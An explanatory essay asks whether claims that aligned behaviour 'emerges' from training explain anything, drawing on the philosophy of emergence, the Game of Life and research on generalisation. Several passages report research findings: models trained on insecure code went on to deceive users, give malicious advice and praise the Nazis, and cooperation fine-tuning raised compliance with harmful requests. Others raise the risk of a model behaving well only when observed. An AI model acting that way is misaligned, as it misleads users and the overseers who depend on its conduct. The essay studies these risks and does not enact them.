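# Claims that aligned behaviour will emerge from training: when they explain and when they hold a place for an explanation

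## What does it mean to say that aligned behaviour emerges from training?

AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems that act as people intend. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, pursue it mostly through training. Those who are hopeful about the results often say that aligned behaviour will "emerge", and researchers who worry about deception and manipulation use the same word for those behaviours. To understand either prediction, we need to know how a language model acquires dispositions and what the speaker means by "emerge".

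### How developers build a language model

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. The weights start random. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output with a desired output and adjusts the weights to make the desired output slightly more likely.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than a hundred experts, describes pre-training as the first and most expensive stage of training. It takes weeks or months of computation on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and uses billions or trillions of examples. At this stage, a language model learns to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a text. The result is a base model, which can continue a threatening letter about as well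 as a recipe.

Many developers then add midtraining, a term with no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) applies it to any phase between pre-training and post-training that uses data more specialised than the general corpus, usually mixed with some of that corpus. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes developers using the stage to strengthen chosen skills such as mathematics and coding. Midtraining matters for alignment because the selected documents can also describe how an AI system ought to behave.

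Post-training turns the result into an assistant. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as conversations with good answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own outputs, a person or a program scores them, and the algorithm makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Some scores are based on human preferences and others on automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct.

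*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) points out that pre-training, fine-tuning and RL all have the same mathematical form. Developers choose a distribution of examples, *D*, and a loss, *ℓ*, which is a number measuring how badly the model did on one example. Training then searches for a model *h* with a low average *ℓ*(*h*, *x*) over examples *x* drawn from *D*. In pre-training, the loss is large when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. Fine-tuning applies the same loss to the chosen answers, and in RL the loss is the reward with its sign reversed.

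Developers directly specify an architecture, data and a score, but they cannot write the finished model's values into the code. An explainer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes a new model's abilities as "discovered, not designed", and the same is true of its dispositions.

Writing the values down does not change this. Anthropic, which makes Claude, publishes a long statement of the character it wants its models to have, Askell and Carlsmith's *Claude's Constitution*. The document enters training as more data and scores. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, Claude models use it to write practice conversations and rank possible responses, and later models train on the results. The company asks readers to keep the "gap between intention and reality" in mind.

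### Why the situations outside training matter most

Bengio and colleagues define alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, where the humans may be developers, users or society at large. For claims about training, the developers' intentions are the natural standard, so aligned behaviour here means behaviour that fits the values and limits the developers intended, whether or not those are good. This includes behaviour when nobody is checking, because a system could behave well only under observation.

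Generalisation is how a model behaves on inputs that differ from those in its training. Some researchers use the word only for success on unfamiliar tasks, but a neutral sense is more useful when discussing values, because a model can apply a bad lesson in new situations as readily as a good one. A test is out-of-distribution when its situations differ in kind from the training data. For a model trained on customer complaints, a new complaint is a familiar kind of input, while being given sole charge of the company's payroll is out-of-distribution.

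Learning to drive shows why the second sort of case matters. A learner who brakes at every pedestrian crossing for thirty lessons may care about pedestrians or about the instructor's good opinion. Both motives produce the same braking during lessons, so the instructor cannot tell which one the learner has. The motive matters when the learner is driving alone at night and somebody steps off the kerb where there is no crossing. No drilled response fits that situation exactly, so what the learner does depends on what he or she took the braking to be for.

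A self-driving network can even get a better training score than a safer one. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua discuss a network that learns to drive by imitating humans. To put made-up numbers on their example, suppose that hazards occupy one moment in 100,000. Network A predicts ordinary road positions slightly better than network B, so its loss is 0.001 lower at each ordinary moment, but its loss is 5 higher at each hazard. Averaged over all driving, A gains about 0.001 from ordinary moments and loses 0.00005 from hazards, so it gets the better imitation score even though it is more likely to hit someone.

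Another difficulty is that training a language model on one narrow behaviour can change others. Askell and Carlsmith give the example of the rule "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics". They suggest that a model taught to follow this rule even when it didn't help the person might become generally more concerned with protecting itself from blame than with the people it talks to. They present this as a risk and don't report an experiment on that rule.

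Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) ran experiments of this general kind in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They raised 24 traits, including cooperation, spitefulness and power-seeking, one at a time in three language models, and scored each altered model on all the other traits. The other traits typically moved about a quarter as far as the targeted trait. Some of these changes were unwelcome. For example, fine-tuning on fifty examples of cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests in all three models, by an average of 0.84 standard deviations.

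These side effects were hard to predict. The best predictor of what fine-tuning would do to one model was the result of the same fine-tuning on other models, with a correlation of 0.71. Claude Opus 5.5's predictions, based on a description of the experiment, had a correlation of about 0.35. Hunter and colleagues ran each combination only once and used fairly small models, so the individual figures deserve some caution. The finding that the effects are generally hard to predict is based on about 240 runs, so it is less likely to be due to chance.

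### Three meanings of "emergent"

Claims that aligned behaviour will emerge are usually about generalisation, but "emerge" also has meanings from other contexts. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, found researchers using "emergent properties" in at least four ways. Philosophers also distinguish weak from strong emergence by whether the higher-level fact could in principle be derived from the lower-level ones. Three uses matter for claims about values.

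"Emergent" can mean **not explicitly trained for**. Researchers have called analogical and legal reasoning emergent in language models because nobody set out to train those abilities. In this sense, the claim that aligned behaviour will emerge from training means that the model will behave as its developers intended in situations for which they gave it no examples and no score. That could turn out to be false, but the word "emerge" adds very little to the claim, because it rules out only one cause, direct training on the behaviour.

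It fits the opposite outcome equally well. In emergent misalignment, a small amount of training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Owain Evans, whose group discovered the effect, said in an interview on the 80,000 Hours Podcast (Qureshi, 2026) that models trained to write insecure code went on to deceive users, give malicious advice and in one case praise the Nazis, though nobody had trained them to do these things either.

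Behaviour that a model was not trained for can still be predictable. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) measures how far the network's internal representation of a prompt is from its representations of the harmful training prompts. The greater this distance before fine-tuning, the less likely the prompt was to elicit misaligned behaviour afterwards.

"Emerge" can mean **appearing suddenly with scale**. Jason Wei and colleagues gave the word this meaning in 2022, for abilities that are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) repeats a standard example, three-digit addition, where accuracy is 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. Researchers dispute whether such jumps are real or come from the way they score the models. In this sense, saying that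 aligned behaviour emerges from training means that models below some size will not be aligned, models above it will be, and the smaller models' scores will not predict the change. A plot of measured alignment against model size could refute this claim by rising smoothly or staying flat.

Bengio and colleagues define emergent capabilities as ones that arise unexpectedly and are hard to predict even with full information about the training setup. Anyone who forecasts that alignment will emerge in this sense is predicting something that is, by that definition, hard to predict. They may still be right, but they need grounds other than the trend in smaller models.

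An ability can also appear suddenly whether or not developers trained for it. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) counts an ability that appears suddenly and unpredictably with scale as emergent "whether the models are explicitly trained on them or not". Good conduct that a company had worked on for years could therefore count as emergent if it appeared in this way.

In the older scientific use, behaviour is emergent when it can be **described by new higher-level variables**. A physicist can predict how water will flow through a pipe from pressure and total mass, without tracking each molecule. These are coarse-grained variables, which are summary quantities that predict a system's behaviour without the microscopic detail. Krakauer and colleagues argue that researchers should call a language model's ability emergent only when they can identify such variables inside the network.

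Krakauer and colleagues argue that good performance on a test cannot establish emergence, because training adjusts every weight individually against a vast body of human text, and a network might have absorbed many separate cases. One candidate they discuss is a network trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found what looked like a compact internal picture of the board in the network. A later study described the same thing as a "bag of heuristics", and Krakauer and colleagues leave the case open.

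Applied to values, the claim is that training will leave the network with a few internal quantities, something like concern for the user's interests, that predict its conduct across many situations without reference to individual weights. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) turn the general standard into three questions that experiments can try to answer. Does a compact mechanism track the ability? Does intervening on the mechanism change the behaviour? Can the behaviour be predicted from the mechanism's state without the details of the weights?

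This sentence makes the strongest claim of the three rewritten ones, but even if true it would not be good news by itself, because a compact variable for malice would pass the same tests. Evans told Qureshi about work in which researchers located internal representations of sycophancy and maliciousness and could turn those traits up or down.

In a looser version of the complex-systems idea, a property of the whole is emergent if it is merely hard to predict from the parts. CSET notes that every ability of a neural network is emergent by that standard. Any aligned behaviour that appeared would then count as emergent, but so would any misaligned behaviour, so the claim that aligned behaviour emerges from training would be hard to get wrong and would tell us little.

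Each of the rewritten sentences can be true or false independently of the others. Suppose a series of models grows steadily more honest with size because developers trained each one on thousands of careful examples. Researchers eventually find a compact representation of honesty that controls what the models say. The models' honesty would then be emergent by the standard of Krakauer and colleagues, though it would be neither sudden nor untrained. Evidence for one version of the claim is therefore not automatically evidence for another. A steep curve on a benchmark doesn't show whether good conduct extends to situations outside training, and Berti and colleagues regard such a curve as neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in the older sense.

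Once a speaker has settled on a meaning, two separate questions remain. One is whether anything could show the claim to be false, and the other is how well the arguments and experiments support it. "Trained models will do things nobody trained them to do" has overwhelming support, but a listener learns almost nothing about values from it. The framework of Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua makes a more informative kind of claim possible. It represents the developers' intention as a large family of specific requirements, each with its own situations, loss and threshold for acceptable performance. Someone could then claim that a model trained on some of the requirements will violate fewer than one in twenty of the rest. Anybody able to draw fresh requirements from the family can check that by counting failures. Until somebody does, the claim is specific but unsupported. Both questions apply equally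 to the view that ordinary training will produce alignment by default and to predictions that it will fail.

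## Is the emergence in question weak or strong?

Philosophers distinguish weak emergence, in which an explanation exists but may be long and hard to find, from strong emergence, which cannot be explained. Predictions about what a trained network will do can only involve the weak kind. Someone who predicts that aligned behaviour will emerge from training therefore can't justify leaving out how by saying that nobody can explain emergent properties.

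### Properties that nobody could deduce

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* credits George Henry Lewes with first using "emergence" for a philosophical position, in 1875. Lewes was one of the British emergentists, who broadly thought that living things are made of ordinary matter but behave in ways that no study of simpler matter would reveal. Another, Samuel Alexander, wrote that we must accept life with "natural piety", because it "admits no explanation".

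The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad gave the group's most exact definition in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives* (1925). He called a property of a whole emergent if nobody could deduce it, "even in theory", from complete knowledge of how the parts are arranged and how they behave alone or in other wholes.

Broad contrasted a clock with silver chloride. A man who has never seen a clock can work out what it will do if he knows how it is put together and has learned the general laws of springs and wheels. Chemists in 1925 could not work out the properties of silver chloride this way. They could study silver, chlorine and all the other compounds of both, and they would still have to examine a sample. Broad thought that the same elements in the same arrangement always give the same substance, but that the law connecting them might be one that people can learn only from the substance itself.

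He did not count a property as emergent merely because it is hard to predict. He imagined a "mathematical archangel" who can do any calculation and can see atoms as easily as we see haystacks. If chemistry works like a clock, the archangel can predict the properties of silver chloride without examining a sample. He would need a sample, as we do, if those properties are emergent.

Broad did not claim to know which was true of chemistry, and later science weakened his example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that emergentism lost its popularity soon afterwards, as quantum chemistry and molecular biochemistry connected levels that had seemed separate. His example shows that a derivation may exist even if nobody has managed to produce one.

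In *Varieties of Emergence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2002) states the modern distinction between strong and weak emergence. A high-level phenomenon is strongly emergent if truths about it are "not deducible even in principle" from truths about the lower level, and weakly emergent if those truths are merely unexpected given the principles that govern the lower level. Strong emergence would mean that a complete list of the laws of physics leaves something out, and that we need further basic laws to connect the levels. Weak emergence has no such consequences.

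### A glider in the Game of Life

The standard example of weak emergence is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each either living or dead, and has only two rules. At each step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are living. A living cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbours are living, and otherwise dies.

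The pattern that players call a glider begins with five living cells, marked O here:

```
step 0     step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4
. O . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . O .    O . O .    . . O .    . O . .    . . O .
O O O .    . O O .    O . O .    . . O O    . . . O
. . . .    . O . .    . O O .    . O O .    . O O O
```

In the first step, the top cell and the left-hand cell in the row of three die because each has only one living neighbour. The other three living cells have two or three living neighbours each and survive. Two dead cells have exactly three living neighbours and come alive: the one above the left end of the row of three, and the one below its middle. After three more steps, the original shape reappears one cell lower and one cell further right.

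The rule is the same for every cell at every step, so these four steps must repeat. After 4*n* steps the glider is *n* cells down and *n* cells to the right, as long as it meets nothing on the way. The rules include nothing about gliders or movement, and no cell ever moves. But the glider's movement still follows from the rules, which is why Chalmers counts such patterns as weakly but not strongly emergent.

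In *Weak Emergence*, Mark Bedau (1997) defines the weak kind differently. He calls a large-scale state of a system weakly emergent if one can derive it from the system's external conditions and the rule governing its parts, "but only by simulation", which means applying the rule repeatedly and seeing what happens. External conditions include the starting state, anything that enters from outside, and the outcome of every chance event.

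By this definition, the position of a lone glider is not emergent, even if it surprises people, because the 4*n* formula gives the position without a simulation. Bedau's own example is the R pentomino, another pattern of five cells, which spreads irregularly, leaving debris and emitting gliders. As far as anyone knew when Bedau was writing, the only way to find out whether it would grow for ever was to run it. Running it shows that it stops growing after 1,103 steps.

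Chalmers's weak emergence depends on what an observer expects, unlike Bedau's. Chalmers makes this explicit in *Thoughts on emergence* (1990): "Emergence is a psychological property." One definition he favoured in those notes covers interesting properties that arise in a system without being among the designer's goals. Oddly, aligned behaviour would not be emergent by that definition, because developers aim at it, while unwanted behaviour would be.

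Bedau, on the other hand, insists that his definition concerns which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them. An ideal calculator would get through the 1,103 steps much faster than we do, but she would still have to go through them. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports an objection by the philosopher Jessica Wilson that a definition based on what can be derived is really about knowledge. Bedau replies, fairly persuasively, that whether a computation has a shortcut does not depend on what anyone knows, just as whether a large number is prime does not depend on who has checked it. He concedes, however, that he has no proof that the R pentomino lacks a shortcut, only the experience of people who have looked for one.

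Wilson (2024), in *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence*, distinguishes strong from weak emergence by causal powers, meaning what a feature can bring about. A strongly emergent feature has at least one power that its physical base lacks, so some physical effects would have no sufficient physical cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a weakly emergent feature has only some of its base's powers and no new ones, and it is independent of that base because it leaves out some of the base's detail. For example, if your brain had been in a slightly different state, you would still have been thirsty and still have reached for the glass.

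### A trained network is more like the clock

A language model produces a reply by arithmetic. A program turns the prompt into numbers, multiplies them by the weights, adds the results, passes them through a simple function and repeats this through many layers. This gives a probability for every possible next word or fragment. The program picks one using a random number, adds it to the end of the text and starts again. The random numbers usually come from a formula too, which gives the same series whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed.

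The weights, the inputs and the seed therefore fix the reply. Broad's archangel could work out from the file of weights what the model would write, without ever having seen a language model run. Broad considered artificial machines the most obvious cases in which the behaviour of the whole follows from the parts. Nobody chose a network's weights one by one, as a clockmaker chooses where each part of a clock goes, but anyone with the file can read them.

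Wilson's test gives the same answer. To be strongly emergent in a network, honesty would need the power to change an output from what the arithmetic alone would produce. To an engineer this would look like a computing error, and she could check for it by running the same calculation on another machine. Wilson argues that human free will is strongly emergent, but no one can run this check on a brain, and it is hard to see which experiment would settle the matter soon. The question is much easier for computers, because people design them so that each state follows from the previous state and the inputs.

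Training is also a computation of this kind. The data, their order, the starting weights, the random choices and the rule for adjusting weights determine the finished network. Someone who predicts that aligned behaviour will emerge from training is therefore predicting the output of one fully specified process, which then becomes the input to another.

One complication is that a model in use receives messages from people, whose behaviour nobody can compute. Bedau's definition allows for this by treating such messages as external conditions, so one can derive only what the model does given a particular input. Claims about values are also conditional, because they concern what a model would do if, say, a company gave it sole charge of the payroll.

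Hardware can also make a run harder to repeat exactly. Chips that do many sums at once can round numbers differently from one run to the next, and small differences can grow. But if the rounding is recorded along with the other conditions, the result still follows from them.

The derivation may be far too long to carry out. Suppose we claim that a model will never reveal a particular password, whatever the prompt. Assume for simplicity that it always chooses the most likely next token from a vocabulary of 100,000, and that prompts and replies are at most 1,000 tokens long. Running the model on all of the roughly 10^5,000 possible prompts would prove or refute the claim, so a derivation exists, although no physical computer could finish it. A shorter derivation might exist, but is not guaranteed to.

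Some questions about computations have no general method of solution, but this doesn't rule out predictions about AI systems, which concern finite periods. The Game of Life shows the difference. Conway proved that its patterns can carry out any computation, so no algorithm can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle down. That question has no time limit, whereas any question about a pattern's first billion steps can be answered by running it.

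### Havlík's argument that the abilities of networks are irreducible

Vladimír Havlík, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, seems to reach the opposite conclusion in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* He argues that nobody can deduce what a network can do from the behaviour of its neurons, the simple units that multiply and add.

Part of Havlík's case is that some shortcuts are unavailable. If every layer of a network only multiplied and added, one could merge all the layers into a single layer that did the same job. Real networks prevent this by applying a nonlinear function between layers, one whose output is not simply proportional to its input. Training is also extremely sensitive to the starting weights. Havlík cites an experiment by Summers and Dinneen in which changing one starting weight by about 10^-10 had as much effect as choosing all of them afresh. A rough copy of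 a training run will therefore not reproduce the network in detail.

Havlík concludes that there is "no analytical way" to get from neurons to abilities, and that one can learn which abilities a network will have only by making them occur. He quotes Bedau on simulation in support. This is good evidence, but not proof, of weak emergence in Bedau's sense. Nonlinearity rules out one way of predicting the outcome without running the training, but there may be others. Sensitivity makes the exact weights unpredictable without the run, but many different sets of weights could still produce much the same conduct.

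Elsewhere in the same paper, Havlík goes further and writes that even a detailed description of each neuron's activity gives no satisfactory way, "in principle and even more so in practice", to deduce how the system generalises. That would be strong emergence by Chalmers's definition, and it conflicts with his concession that, in theory, a trained network with fixed weights always gives the same output for the same input. A full description of the network's activity on an unfamiliar input includes the activity of the output neurons, and therefore the network's response. A collection of such descriptions is a record of how the network generalises.

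He may mean only that we cannot deduce the abilities from individual neurons. That is true, but we also cannot deduce how a clock behaves from its individual parts. Broad's definition lets the archangel know how the parts are arranged, so this would not make the abilities emergent in Broad's sense.

Havlík also appeals to physics, where philosophers still dispute whether the laws of heat follow from the mechanics of particles without help from large-scale observation. Chalmers answers this type of argument by pointing out that even if the laws of chemistry did not follow from the laws of physics, someone who knew where every atom was could plausibly work out where every molecule was. Similarly, even if no general law of honesty could be derived for a network, each of its honest and dishonest answers might still follow from its weights. Havlík makes a reasonable case that networks are weakly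 emergent in Bedau's sense, but not that their behaviour is strongly emergent.

### What a person who predicts alignment can still say

If a network behaves well, there will be a reason in its weights, and a reason in the data and training process why the weights came out that way. Somebody who predicts good behaviour therefore cannot treat it as a brute fact, to be accepted with what Alexander called natural piety. They can claim only that it has no short explanation.

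This may well be true of some behaviour. Bedau points out that a derivation by simulation can contain too much accidental detail for anyone to follow, and can hide a simpler explanation at a larger scale. For example, a complete record of the arithmetic by which a model turned down a bribe would be correct, but almost nobody would learn anything from it.

But if running the system is the only way to find out what it does, then nobody knows beforehand, including the person making the prediction. Somebody who announced at step 200 that the R pentomino would settle down, on the grounds that order emerges, would have been right by luck. It is hard to maintain both that there is no shortcut to finding out how a network will behave and that one already knows whether the behaviour will be good or bad.

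One of two respectable ways around this problem is to rely on frequencies. Bedau describes filling the grid at random and watching whether a glider soon appears. In one of his pictures, no glider has appeared after 115 steps, while another shows one after 26. Nobody can tell in general from the starting pattern whether a glider will soon appear, but anyone who runs many patterns can measure how often gliders appear and state a law of probability. Hunter and colleagues did something similar when they used the effects of fine-tuning on some models to predict its effects on another. Such a forecast needs no derivation, but it is reliable only to the extent that the observed cases resemble the predicted one. For example, small models under supervision may be a poor sample of large ones acting alone.

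The other way is to find the equivalent of the glider. Once someone had noticed the pattern, predicting those five cells four million steps ahead took one line of arithmetic instead of running all four million steps. Coarse-grained variables such as temperature save work in the same way, and Rizi (2025), in *What is emergence, after all?*, shows how their reliability can depend on the size of the system. The relative uncertainty in the temperature of a gas is about one divided by the square root of the number of particles. That is 10% for a hundred particles, which makes temperature a crude guide, but only one part in a hundred billion for 10^22 particles, so we can ignore the individual particles.

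In the sense of emergence that Krakauer and colleagues prefer, a claim that aligned behaviour will emerge is a claim about a variable of this sort. For a glider, one can say exactly which pattern it is, show that the rules preserve it, and say what would destroy it, such as a collision with other living cells. A claim that a disposition to be honest will emerge needs the equivalent of all three, including an account of what would destroy the disposition. Calling the disposition "weakly emergent" provides none of them, which is roughly the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint about the word "emergence".

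### Consciousness and moral facts

Broad thought that even if chemistry were entirely mechanical, the archangel could never predict what ammonia smells like. He could predict that nitrogen and hydrogen form ammonia, that it dissolves readily in water, and how it affects the lining of the nose and the nerves behind it. Chalmers likewise thinks that consciousness is the one clear case of strong emergence. Many philosophers disagree, but if he is right, perhaps nobody could deduce from a model's weights whether it has any experiences.

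If the model had experience, that would matter a great deal for how people ought to treat it, but it would not change a forecast of what the model does. The archangel can still predict the sneeze even though he cannot predict the smell. Chalmers separates emergent qualities from emergent behaviour for this reason, and a system could have one without the other. If experience in a network were an extra quality with no effects, the outputs would be the same. If it were part of the physical process, the arithmetic would already include its effects. Experience would make a difference only if it made the computer depart from the calculated result, and that would show up as the computing error described above. So someone who thinks that a conscious AI would be kinder has to point to something in the computation that makes it kinder.

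Moral facts raise a similar question. The philosopher G. E. Moore held that goodness depends on natural facts without being one of them. If so, someone might know everything about a network and still not know whether its conduct was good. Judging whether conduct is aligned already requires knowing what the developers intended, which is not in the weights. If they intended the model to do whatever is morally right, the judge needs moral knowledge too. But she needs it to grade the output, not to predict which words the model will produce, which takes only the weights, the input and the seed.

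Some people expect a sufficiently intelligent system to discover what is right and then do it. Even if there are moral truths to discover, they can affect a model's behaviour only through things like the texts it trains on, the scores people give it and the steps of its own reasoning, all of which are part of the computation. Anyone who makes this prediction therefore needs to explain how the computation would arrive at the moral truth and why the system would then act on it.

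## When does the word "emerges" explain something?

Saying that a behaviour emerges explains the behaviour if the speaker names a process specific enough for a listener to predict what will happen and to notice if the process is the wrong one. Otherwise the listener learns only that the speaker expects there to be a cause.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky's much-discussed essay *The Futility of Emergence* (2007) criticises the word by comparing emergence with vitalism, the discarded theory that living things contain a special force. He starts from a common definition of emergent behaviour as behaviour that arises from the interaction of many low-level elements. Taken literally, this definition fits everything larger than a quark, one of the particles that make up protons and neutrons. Nobody would accept "It's not a quark!" as an explanation of a market crash, and he thinks "It's an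 emergent phenomenon!" is no better.

Yudkowsky calls the word "the junk food of curiosity". He also complains that people who have just heard that intelligence is emergent may feel they have learned something, but can't predict anything about minds that they couldn't predict before.

He suggests two exercises. One is to delete the word and see whether we would expect anything different. If we delete "emergent" from "The behaviour of an ant colony is the emergent outcome of interactions among many ants", we still expect exactly the same behaviour from the colony. The other is to replace "emergent" with "magical". "Intelligence is a magical phenomenon" sounds sillier than "Intelligence is an emergent phenomenon", but both are compatible with the same observations of what intelligent creatures do.

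To state the idea behind both exercises more exactly, let *B* be everything else the speaker has told us and *E* the statement that the behaviour is emergent. *E* adds a prediction only if P(*O* | *B* and *E*) differs from P(*O* | *B*) for some observation *O*. If the two probabilities are equal for every possible observation of the behaviour, the word "emergent" is a placeholder.

Yudkowsky doesn't object to "X emerges from Y" when Y is "some specific, detailed model with internal moving parts". For example, gravity arises from the curvature of spacetime, and general relativity lets physicists calculate how. They couldn't calculate anything from the claim that gravity is due to "arisence".

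This exemption is narrower than it looks. "Aligned behaviour emerges from training" has the right grammar, but "training" covers many processes, including training on insecure code that made models deceptive. Nobody could work out how a model will behave from knowing only that it was trained. By contrast, the network scientist Petter Holme (2023), in *A better way of thinking about emergence*, points to computer models that start with the behaviour of individual starlings and reproduce the movement and changing density of the flock. Anyone who doubts such a model can test it by changing how the birds respond to one another and seeing whether the flock changes as it should.

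Holme proposes treating emergence as a type of explanation, like causation. A causal explanation connects events at one level, while an emergent one connects a large-scale pattern to what happens at a smaller scale. He also suggests replacing "emergence" with "causality" in grand statements about it. For example, the claim that AI systems will become good through causality is uninformative because it doesn't say which causes will make them good.

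### What readers said in the word's defence

Many readers replied to Yudkowsky that they used the word as an informative description and had never considered it an explanation.

On one account, to call something emergent is to deny that anybody designed or directs it. People used to think that the queen controlled a bee colony, but the colony's activity results from many bees acting separately. Someone who calls its order emergent is telling us not to look for the queen's instructions. Similarly, people who say that nobody can impose democracy from above are making a claim that a government could refute by imposing it. One reader derived a medical prediction that a child who lost half their brain might keep many mental abilities if these arise from neurons that can organise themselves in more than one way, but would be extraordinarily impaired if each ability depended on a fixed part of the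 brain. Some children who have had half their brain removed do manage well.

These are real predictions, but each depends on a claim more specific than "emerges", such as the claim that neurons can take over one another's functions. How informative the word itself is depends on whether anyone believes the alternative. Some philosophers think no arrangement of simple electronic switches could ever understand Chinese, so an engineer who tells them that understanding would emerge from the whole system is disagreeing about something important. For a language model, the alternative would be that a programmer wrote the values in by hand, and nobody who knows how these models work believes that.

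Other readers used "emergent" for processes whose outcome can be found only by running them, much as Bedau does. One example was Langton's ant, an imaginary ant on an endless grid of white squares. The ant turns right on a white square and left on a black one, changes the square's colour, and moves forward one square. It makes some symmetrical patterns at first, and then its track looks random until around step 10,000, when it settles into a cycle of 104 steps that carries it away diagonally, building what people call a highway. As with the R pentomino, calling the result emergent in this sense means that we have to run the ant, but doesn't help us predict whether it will build a highway or a spiral.

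A more modest defence is that scientists use the word to mark a problem that deserves study. One reader compared this to programmers who name a function first and write the code for it later. That is a sensible way to begin, but a missing step in an argument about AI can go unnoticed, whereas a program that calls an unwritten function stops with an error message.

*Reply to The Futility of Emergence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, challenges the deletion exercise. "Consciousness is an emergent phenomenon" is more informative than "consciousness is a phenomenon", because it implies that consciousness depends on how the parts of a system interact and that the parts don't have it. The objection is fair, because the result of the exercise depends on what the rest of the sentence contains. The sentence about ants loses nothing only because it already mentions their interactions. Substituting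 "magical" has a similar weakness, since most people who call something emergent mean to deny that it is magic. It is safer to ask what the sentence leads us to expect. When consciousness is called emergent, we learn something about what sort of thing it is, but this doesn't help us predict what a conscious creature will do.

### Ferromagnetism and its absence

One exchange in the comments on the essay shows how the two sides talked past each other. A reader offered ferromagnetism (the property that lets iron become a permanent magnet) and superconductivity (the flow of electricity without resistance) as perfect examples of emergence. Yudkowsky agreed, but said the problem was that non-ferromagnetism and non-superconductivity were emergent too.

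Another reader replied that they were not, since a non-magnetic lump consists of smaller non-magnetic lumps and nothing new has appeared in the whole. Someone else suggested that by "non-superconductivity" Yudkowsky had meant ordinary conduction, which single particles don't have either.

The objector showed that the word need not apply to everything. If "emergent" means that a whole has a property none of its parts has, then an iron bar's magnetism is emergent and a plank's lack of magnetism isn't. But we can sort things this way only after we find out which are magnetic.

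The physics of iron shows what is missing. Each atom in a piece of iron acts as a small magnet. Neighbouring atoms tend to line up, and heat knocks them out of line. In the simplest theory of this, the average alignment *m*, which runs from 0 for none to 1 for perfect, satisfies the equation

*m* = tanh(*m* × *T*c / *T*)

Here *T* is the temperature measured from absolute zero, and *T*c is the temperature at which the magnetism disappears, about 770°C for iron. The function tanh rises from zero and levels off at 1. Above *T*c the only solution is *m* = 0, so the iron is not ferromagnetic. At half of *T*c, there is a stable solution at *m* ≈ 0.96, which is nearly perfect alignment.

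The same equation therefore explains why ferromagnetism occurs under some conditions and not others. Someone who knew only that the magnetic properties of iron emerge from its atoms could not tell you whether a magnet would pick up a piece of iron at 800°C. Yudkowsky was right on this point, and the objector's definition, though clear, doesn't help. A forecast about AI values needs an equivalent of this equation, because we want to know which conditions lead to good conduct and which to bad.

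The objector also said that hardly anybody outside philosophy uses emergence as an explanation, so Yudkowsky was attacking a mistake few people make. The objection has some merit, since the essay quotes nobody making the mistake, but some people do make it. In a later discussion, *Seq Rerun The Futility of Emergence*, a reader mentions a neuroeconomics textbook which suggests that some psychological phenomena may be impossible in principle to reduce to lower-level science because they are "emergent", though the reader adds that this is a side point in an otherwise useful book. Havlík uses the idea similarly in remarking that nobody could deduce, even in principle, how a neural network generalises.

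### Heil's case against the term

The philosopher John Heil wants people to stop using the word. In *The Last Word on Emergence* (2023), he criticised Wilson's account and concluded that the ideas behind talk of emergence in general are "largely lacking in merit". He made the case to a wider audience in *Emergence explains nothing and is bad science*, which describes how scientists apply the term to the origin of life and to the appearance of particles after the Big Bang.

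Heil finds the disagreement over the word more worrying than most disagreements in philosophy. Philosophers also argue about what causation is, but they agree on clear examples of it. He argues that the competing accounts of emergence seem to be about entirely different things. The glider is evidence for his view, since it counts as emergent by Chalmers's definition but not by Bedau's.

Heil shows that "emerges" is ambiguous when it is left unexplained, but that doesn't make every use of it bad science. Bry Willis, a reader who commented on Heil's article, offered a better criterion, which is that the word is bad science only when it replaces a mechanism. Chemists can use it harmlessly about the properties of water, for example, because they explain those properties by how hydrogen and oxygen combine.

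### Emergent relative to a theory

In 1948, the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed a way to use the word "emergent" without the mystery. They argued that calling a property emergent makes sense only if you say what it is emergent relative to, just as you have to say what a line is parallel to.

Their definition requires the speaker to specify a theory *T*, what counts as a part, and a class *G* of facts about the parts. A property of a whole is emergent relative to these if one cannot use *T* to deduce it from all the facts in *G*.

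Suppose we have two 1.5-volt batteries, and *G* includes only the voltage of each. We can't deduce the voltage of the pair, because it is 3 volts if they are connected end to end and 1.5 if they are connected side by side. The pair's voltage is therefore emergent relative to that *G*. If we add the wiring to *G*, we can deduce the voltage using ordinary circuit theory, so it is no longer emergent, even though the batteries haven't changed.

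Hempel and Oppenheim used the same idea against Broad, who thought that chemists could learn the properties of a compound only by examining a sample. In 1871, Dmitri Mendeleev used regularities among the known elements to predict germanium, which chemists didn't discover until 1886, and several properties of its compounds. A property that is emergent relative to current theories may therefore not be emergent relative to later ones.

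Let *T* be what researchers currently know about how neural networks learn, let the parts be the training documents and scores, and let *G* contain the features of them that anyone has measured. Nobody can yet deduce aligned behaviour from those features, so it is emergent in this sense, but so is misaligned behaviour. This can change as researchers learn more. For example, emergent misalignment became slightly less emergent when researchers found that they could partly predict it from distances inside the network.

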